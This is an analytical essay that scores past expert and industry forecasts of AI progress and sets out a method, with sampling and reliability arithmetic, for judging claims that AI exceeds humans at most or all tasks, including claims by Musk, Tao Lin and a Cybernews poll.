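A Brier score requires a probability, so a forecast given as a date has to be converted into one first. If researchers thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply about a 4.5% chance within the first two, for a score of 0.91. Their actual answers for 2026 may have been somewhat higher or lower.

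The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with the same survey's date of 2042 for machines that do every task better than human workers. Researchers may not have counted solving famous problems among human workers' tasks. If so, they wrongly expected machines to exceed people at every ordinary task before solving a famous problem.

The LEAP panel did better on a similar question, though it answered later. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. Murphy and colleagues report a forecast of 60% by 2040, which scores 0.16. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more and another quarter gave about 30% or less. Forecasts of 81% and 30% score 0.04 and 0.49.

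Scores are comparable only when people answer the same question with the same deadline, so the typical panelist's score doesn't show better forecasting than Todd's, whose 7% forecast scored 0.86. Todd's deadline was 2027, and allowing another 13 years makes a high probability much easier to give.

### Forecasts for 2025

A survey of 421 people provides a fairer comparison, because they all forecast the same outcomes for the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the questions, which people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI later compared the answers with the results:

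| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
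| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Overall, about 77% of the forecasters' ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% they were aiming for. But there were only seven outcomes, so one or two more surprises could have changed that figure a lot.

The median FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch found that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median afterward was about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups gave a median of 40%.

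On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches an engineer's reference solution. Skilled machine learning engineers who had eight hours scored 0.66 at the median and 1.22 at the 90th percentile. The AI's score of 1.13 falls between these, but it covers only five of the seven tasks.

The survey also shows how much a few questions can affect an average. Forecasters gave probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch counted all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But OpenAI had changed its rating system in the meantime, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to void the weapons question. Excluding that question improves the average to 0.14.

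People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores on Epoch's scale averaged −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

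This result can't settle the argument between believers and doubters, because few real doubters took the survey. The organizers recruited mainly through X and their own newsletter, and 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Also, some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think that benchmarks leave out most of what makes workers useful.

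### Company leaders

Todd finds that AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. When they predicted something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Elon Musk's predictions fit that rule poorly. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. Taylor rates this as mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk predicted an AI "smarter than any human at anything" by the end of 2026. The models that failed Epoch's office tasks in November 2026 fell far short of that standard. His newer prediction about digital tasks runs to the end of 2027, so his deadline has stayed a year or two away.

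Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer with his March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor rates this as false "in the relevant sense", because lines of code are a poor measure of programming. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, 18 months after the prediction. Eighteen months is just within Todd's range, but the figure covers only one company.

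Some bold predictions came true. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Todd notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy". However, Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would complete more than four tasks from a list of difficult ones by the end of 2025.

Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor checked, nine predicted more AI progress than occurred. One predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model Taylor cites scored 37.2%. Differences in sampling may explain why this seems to contradict the panel results. Taylor collected striking public statements, and people who make such statements tend to expect dramatic progress. Panel members all answer the same question, including those who would never have volunteered a forecast.

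### Jobs, growth and revenue

Most forecasters, including Todd, were roughly right that AI would have had little effect on employment and GDP by now, but they were much less accurate about AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

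AI revenue can far exceed forecasts while GDP hardly changes. Revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it replaces spending on other software and services.

Predicting little change takes less skill than it may seem, because GDP growth and employment change slowly in most years. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an economic upheaval at 2% each year, another puts it at 20%, and the upheaval comes in the tenth year. After nine years, their average Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.04, so the first looks 100 times better. After the tenth, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.096 and 0.100.

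The next few years may not show which of the two views is right either. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey in which economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth.

### Which questions resolve first

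The AI forecasts that people can score today are a biased sample. In the XPT, only 38 of 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute reviewed them. Short-term questions resolve first, and many of those about AI concern benchmarks, because a benchmark produces a clear number on a known date. Those benchmarks disproportionately test mathematics and programming, where AI has improved especially fast.

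Questions with distant deadlines add another bias, because the only answer that can come early is "yes". Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening by 2040, and 50 of them will happen. If five have happened by 2026, every resolved question is a "yes", and the forecaster seems to have underestimated AI five times out of five. The 50 questions whose answer is "no" won't resolve until 2040. The LEAP panel's success on the Millennium Prize question is therefore a poor guide to its other forecasts for that year. The same bias affects any review that counts a year-end forecast as too low once AI beats it, since forecasts that may prove too high can't be judged until December.

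Short-term accuracy is also little evidence of who is right in the long term. The XPT found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their views on humanity's long-term risks, and their accuracy on those risks cannot yet be tested directly.

### From benchmark errors to a broad share

A forecast that is wrong by the same amount of time can miss by many more percentage points on a benchmark than on a broad share of tasks. FrontierMath scores rose by 54 points between the end of 2025 and September 2026. In the MIT study, success on text-based tasks rose by about eight points a year. If AI were one year ahead of a forecaster's expectations on everything, the forecast could be more than 50 points too low for FrontierMath but only about eight points too low for text-based tasks. Forecast errors are therefore better expressed in time than in percentage points.

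A forecasting error in one field may not carry over to others. AI could be decades ahead of forecasts in mathematics and on schedule in negotiation. This matters for LEAP's AGI threshold, because its date depends on the slowest occupation.

AI can also reach a milestone long before it succeeds at most tasks of the same kind. The AI Impacts question about open problems requires only one success. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved at least 372 of the 4,000 problems the company gave them, or about 9%. This is a major achievement because people had failed to solve these problems, but a forecaster who expected AI to solve few open problems would have been much less wrong about the share than about the milestone.

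The errors still give forecasters some reason to predict earlier dates for AI exceeding human performance on a broad share of tasks. Forecasts were too low in mathematics, programming, hacking and computer use, which suggests that many people underestimated general progress as well as progress in particular fields. The size of the change should depend on how a forecaster arrived at the original date. A forecaster who assumed that time horizons would double every seven months should redo the calculation with four months, but these results are much less informative about a date that depends on skills no benchmark measures.

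## How to judge a claim that AI exceeds humans at most or all tasks

Public claims about AI often lack the definition, deadline and scoring rule that a forecasting panel gets. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so no result could prove them wrong. The term "AGI" doesn't supply these itself. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term once appeared only in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

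### Five steps

1. Find the quantifier in the speaker's own words. Unlike "any" and "most", "almost all" has no fixed value, so whoever judges the claim has to choose one, such as 95%, and say so. News reports can't be trusted for this step, as the softened version of Musk's prediction showed.

2. Fill in the task set, weights, human comparator, win condition and test setup. Where the speaker left something out, try both the most generous and the strictest reasonable reading. If the claim is true on both or false on both, the missing detail doesn't matter.

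3. Ask what observation would refute the claim, and when someone could make it. If nothing would, the claim only expresses confidence.

4. Match the claim to evidence of the same kind, with similar tasks, people and rules for winning. A result against freelancers says little about the best specialist alive.

5. State what nobody has measured, and how much of the task set it makes up.

### Counterexamples and samples

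A single counterexample refutes the claim that AI exceeds humans at all tasks, but refuting the claim for most tasks takes counterexamples that cover at least half of the tasks by weight. If a critic finds 1,000 tasks in O*NET that people still do better, AI could still be ahead on the other 17,797, or 95% of the list. Similarly, finding 1,000 tasks that AI does better doesn't show that it exceeds humans at most tasks, because those are only 5% of the list.

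A fair sample of tasks can support or count against the claim that AI exceeds humans at most tasks. With 400 equally weighted tasks drawn at random, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the claim is probably true if AI outperforms humans on more than 55% of them and probably false if it does so on less than 45%. If the result is between 45% and 55%, the sample is too small to decide.

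No sample can prove that AI exceeds humans at every task. If AI won all 400 sampled tasks, we could be 95% confident that it would win at least 99.3% of the whole list, but people could still be ahead on up to about 140 tasks.

A counterexample needs checking too. It has to be a recent result in which people beat the best current AI, with suitable tools and on repeated attempts. The first scores for reading analog clocks, for example, greatly overstate the weakness that remains. A weakness today can't refute a prediction about the end of 2027, though it can make the prediction less likely.

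### Claimants who choose their own tests

Suppose AI outperforms humans on four of ten good tests. A company can publish only those four, and a critic only the other six, without either misreporting a score.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) scores definitions of AGI as high, partial or low on five criteria, according to how well they would let independent judges reach a verdict. One kind of definition counts a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. This kind scores poorly, mainly because it leaves "human" unspecified and lets the claimant pick the tasks after seeing the results.

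The table compares that definition with the educated-adult test of ten mental abilities. The last column applies the same rules to the forecasting question about 400 frozen O*NET tasks:

| Criterion | "Most cognitive tasks" | Educated-adult test | 400 frozen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test whose result others can reproduce | Partial | High | High |
| Breadth across areas fixed in advance | Low | High | High |
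| A stated position on whether the AI must set its own goals | Low | Partial | Low |
| A precise standard of comparison | Low | High | High |
| A rule that keeps its meaning over time | Low | Partial | High |

The criteria are therefore fair to performance-based definitions. A well-specified one scores about as well as the educated-adult test, and its one low score would disappear if the question stated whether a person may guide the AI.

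The comparison in the paper is less fair. Aguilera Briones wrote the "most cognitive tasks" definition by combining common formulations, but took the definitions in the other four scored groups from published documents. Morris and colleagues' levels also rank AI by its performance against people, yet the paper puts them in a separate group, where they score high on breadth. The low scores therefore apply to vague definitions, and a definition based on performance doesn't have to be vague. Aguilera Briones also scored every definition alone and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other judges would agree.

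The paper adds an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who can change it. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows why this matters. Under terms dating from 2019, OpenAI could apparently decide whether it had reached AGI, and the decision would affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration. In April 2026 they removed technological milestones from the remaining payment terms. A claim can be true even if the company making it gains from the verdict, but that interest is a good reason to have someone else choose the tasks.

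### Three claims from late 2026

Here is what three recent claims specify:

| | Musk | Tao Lin | Cybernews poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | "Anything" | "Almost every" | "A wide range" |
| Task set | Digital tasks | Fields such as programming, filmmaking and politics | Intellectual tasks, including some the AI wasn't trained for |
| Weights | Irrelevant at 100% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human comparator | Not stated | Best expert | Well-trained person |
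| Win condition | "Superhuman" | As good or better | At least as good |
| Test setup | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date | End of 2027 | About the end of 2027 | Already true, according to 22.3% |

#### Musk: anything digital

Musk's prediction covers "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)". Raj reports that Musk made it in a conversation about hacking, after Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, had been discussing AI agents that found and exploited an unknown software flaw. The agents' success is impressive evidence about hacking, but hacking is only one kind of digital task.

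A fair reading of the prediction is that AI will at least match the best people at every digital task that doesn't depend on being human, and beat them wherever there is room for improvement. Read literally, as superhuman performance at every task, the prediction can't come true. Nobody can copy a file better than perfectly, so AI can't be superhuman at that, except perhaps in speed. Nor can AI do better than a person at reporting that person's own opinion in an online survey.

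A single digital task at which people still reliably beat every AI system on December 31, 2027, would refute even this version. Current candidates include reading clocks and doing Epoch AI's office tasks. Some of these weaknesses may disappear within a year, but critics need only one remaining weakness and can search thousands of tasks for it, so the prediction will very probably fail. A claim about "most digital tasks" would be much more plausible, and the 400-task test would be the right way to check it.

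The claim has also changed. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, reports that in September Musk predicted AI could outperform humans across all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. This prediction is no longer limited to digital work and allows another year. The two predictions need separate scores, because otherwise the earlier one could be counted as correct even if it came true only by the later deadline.

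#### Lin: almost every field

Tao Lin works at Anthropic on safeguards, which block harmful requests to Claude. In an interview published in November 2026, Lin predicted "broadly superhuman AI" in about 1.3 years, around the end of 2027. Indulge Express' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* quotes him defining this as "as good as or better than the best expert at almost every field". Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that the forecast is his own and not Anthropic's position. Palisade Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI and opposes building superhuman AI for now, conducted the interview.

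Lin's claim is better specified than Musk's because Lin names a comparator and counts ties. "Almost every" also allows exceptions, so one counterexample won't refute the claim. But to test it, someone would have to fix a list of fields, set a threshold such as 95 out of 100, and decide what winning means in each field. Viewers could compare films without knowing which ones AI made. A fair contest in politics is hard to think of, since an AI can't run for office.

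Most existing evidence compares AI with people below the level of the best experts, such as working professionals or freelancers. In the earlier bell-curve example, the AI's mean standing would have to rise from 1.5 to about four standard deviations above the human mean before it beat someone at the 99th percentile on 95% of tasks, and the best expert is better still. Results against top specialists cover only two of many fields, proving theorems and, less securely, designing AI experiments.

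Continued employment wouldn't refute Lin's forecast, because he expects "a large gap" between AI being able to replace everyone and actually doing so, partly due to a shortage of robots. The headlines were about his view that nearly all humans will eventually become permanently unemployable, but when asked whether that would happen within 15 months, he said no, according to Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a* (2026).

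The forecast also lacks a probability. People Matters quotes Lin as having "timelines of something like 1.3 years", which could mean an even chance by then or near certainty. If broadly superhuman AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, a 50% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a 90% forecast 0.81. Lin may have seen models that outsiders haven't, which is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but people at AI companies have often expected advances too soon.

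#### The poll: AGI already exists

The Cybernews poll is evidence about what researchers believe. Playtech reports that it ran online from October 1 to 9, 2026, among 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Of these, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI already exists. Even if they were a random sample of researchers in the field, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. A sample as large as AI Impacts' 1,580 would have a margin of two points. But online polls seldom use random samples, and the margin of error doesn't account for who chose to answer.

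Some respondents also seem to have understood the questions differently. If AGI exists, current methods must have been enough to build it, yet only 19.4%, or 20 people, said current methods are sufficient. At least three of the 23 therefore gave some other answer. They may have been thinking of a more advanced system than the one in the definition. Just over half of all respondents said AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. For superintelligence, which would far exceed the best experts, the figure was 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

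The definition requires much less than exceeding humans at most tasks, since "a wide range" could be far less than half. All 23 researchers could be right under this definition even if AI remained behind people at most intellectual tasks.

Aguilera Briones examined a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold if AGI requires only success on a suitable set of tasks. It fails if AI must match the adult across the full range of mental abilities, because evidence from 2024 and 2025 showed that models had severe gaps, above all in storing new memories. The models also did badly at unfamiliar puzzles, though the ARC-AGI-3 results show that this weakness has since shrunk a lot.

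Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can reply that the stricter standard tests the wrong thing. If a system does most of what educated adults get paid for, it seems odd to withhold the label because its memory doesn't work like theirs. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for choosing one definition over another, but wants people to make that choice openly. The argument is convincing for a claim about a share of tasks, because a lack of memory should count against the AI only where it makes the work worse, as it might for an assistant who has to remember a client's preferences for months.

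### From tasks to whole jobs

Even a correct claim about most tasks may not extend to jobs, because many jobs need every step to go right. If a job has 20 necessary tasks, and an AI succeeds at each 95% of the time independently of the others, its chance of completing the whole job is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

To complete the job 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each task about 99.7% of the time.

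Checking and retrying can change the figure a lot. Let p be the chance of success on one attempt and c the chance that a check catches a failure. If the AI gets one retry whenever a check catches a failure, its chance of success on each task becomes

p + (1 − p) × c × p

The results for p = 0.95 are:

| Failures that checks catch | Success on each task | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
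| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

This assumes that checks never reject good work and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the AI failed because it lacks a skill, it will probably fail again, and the figure stays near 36%.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. If all the failures fall on the same 5% of jobs, perhaps because those jobs are unusually hard, the AI completes the other 95%. If no two failures fall on the same job, each job contains exactly one, and the AI completes none. A 95% success rate on tasks can therefore mean that the AI completes anywhere from 0% to 95% of whole jobs.

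A person who succeeds at each of the 20 tasks 95% of the time also has a 36% chance of completing the job, so the AI isn't necessarily worse than a human. Whether AI can replace the worker often depends on its weakest task. Suppose an AI succeeds 99% of the time on 19 of the tasks and 20% of the time on the last. It beats the person on 95% of the tasks but completes the whole job only 17% of the time, compared with 36% for the person. If the AI does the 19 tasks and the person does the last one, they complete the job 78% of the time. An employer would then have good reason to use AI for nearly all the tasks and still keep the worker.

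### The case for near-term broad superiority

Rauch told Musk that people were almost running out of "but it can't do this one other thing". The best argument that AI will soon surpass humans is a more careful version of that remark. AI has improved quickly on tests of mathematics, programming, hacking, unfamiliar games and paid work. Several tests looked out of reach when they were released, but AI beat them within about a year. Most of the weaknesses that doubters named in 2025 have shrunk or disappeared, so the ones they name now probably will too.

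The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, which multiplied the odds of success by 27. If the odds are multiplied by 27 again by December 2027, the score will reach 95%. The 2.5% score was based on only six successes, but the same calculation with a starting score of 4% still gives 92%. If the log-odds rise only half as fast as they did from 2.5% to 41.3%, the score will be 79%. All three projections are well above what "most" requires.

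One reply is that part of the rise came from a better test setup. A more basic reply is that even a score of 95% on this test would only mean that AI matches freelancers on work that can be specified in a brief and delivered as a file. The rapid gains support the claim that AI exceeds ordinary professionals at "most" gradable digital work, but they are much weaker support for the claim that it exceeds the best expert in "almost every field".

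NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, expects superintelligence within 12 to 18 months even though he calls AI's abilities "spiky", with superhuman strength in mathematics and weaknesses in common sense. Turner thinks the important question is whether AI acquires the right combination of skills, especially persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. An AI with that combination could be enormously powerful while still losing to people on many tasks. The share of tasks on which AI exceeds humans would then be a poor guide to its power, and its power wouldn't be evidence that it exceeds humans at most tasks.

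### The case against

Much of the work people do has no test. Almost nobody has compared AI with people at settling disputes or running a team over several months, so doubters can reasonably refuse to extend a trend from office documents to such work. But the lack of a test doesn't show that AI would fail. Research taste was once a standard example of something AI lacked, but when researchers tested part of it in 2026, the best model did better than the experts. Estimates for unmeasured work should be given as a range, because counting it all as human wins would be as wrong as counting it all as AI wins.

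Reliability is a stronger objection to claims about jobs than to claims about tasks. The 20-task calculation shows how a small failure rate can ruin a long piece of work, and an AI that can't tell when it has failed won't retry. Proponents answer that software can check some work automatically and that AI systems can review one another's work. This works well for computer programs and proofs but less well for reports, because models tend to overrate their own work, as Epoch found.

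Doubters also say that AI lacks judgment, and the models' faults in Epoch's research tasks give this some support. But "judgment" can easily become a name for whatever AI hasn't done yet. A doubter who relies on it should meet the same standard as Musk or Lin, by naming tasks that require judgment and the result that would change their mind. A fair example would be an Epoch editor accepting a model's newsletter article without rewriting it.

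Finally, few tests have a good human baseline, and hardly any measure the best specialists. Most claims that AI exceeds every human are therefore unsupported, but this doesn't show that people are ahead. Measured human scores are sometimes surprisingly low, as with Mercor's junior accountants, so assuming without a measurement that people would get nearly everything right may wrongly put them ahead of AI.
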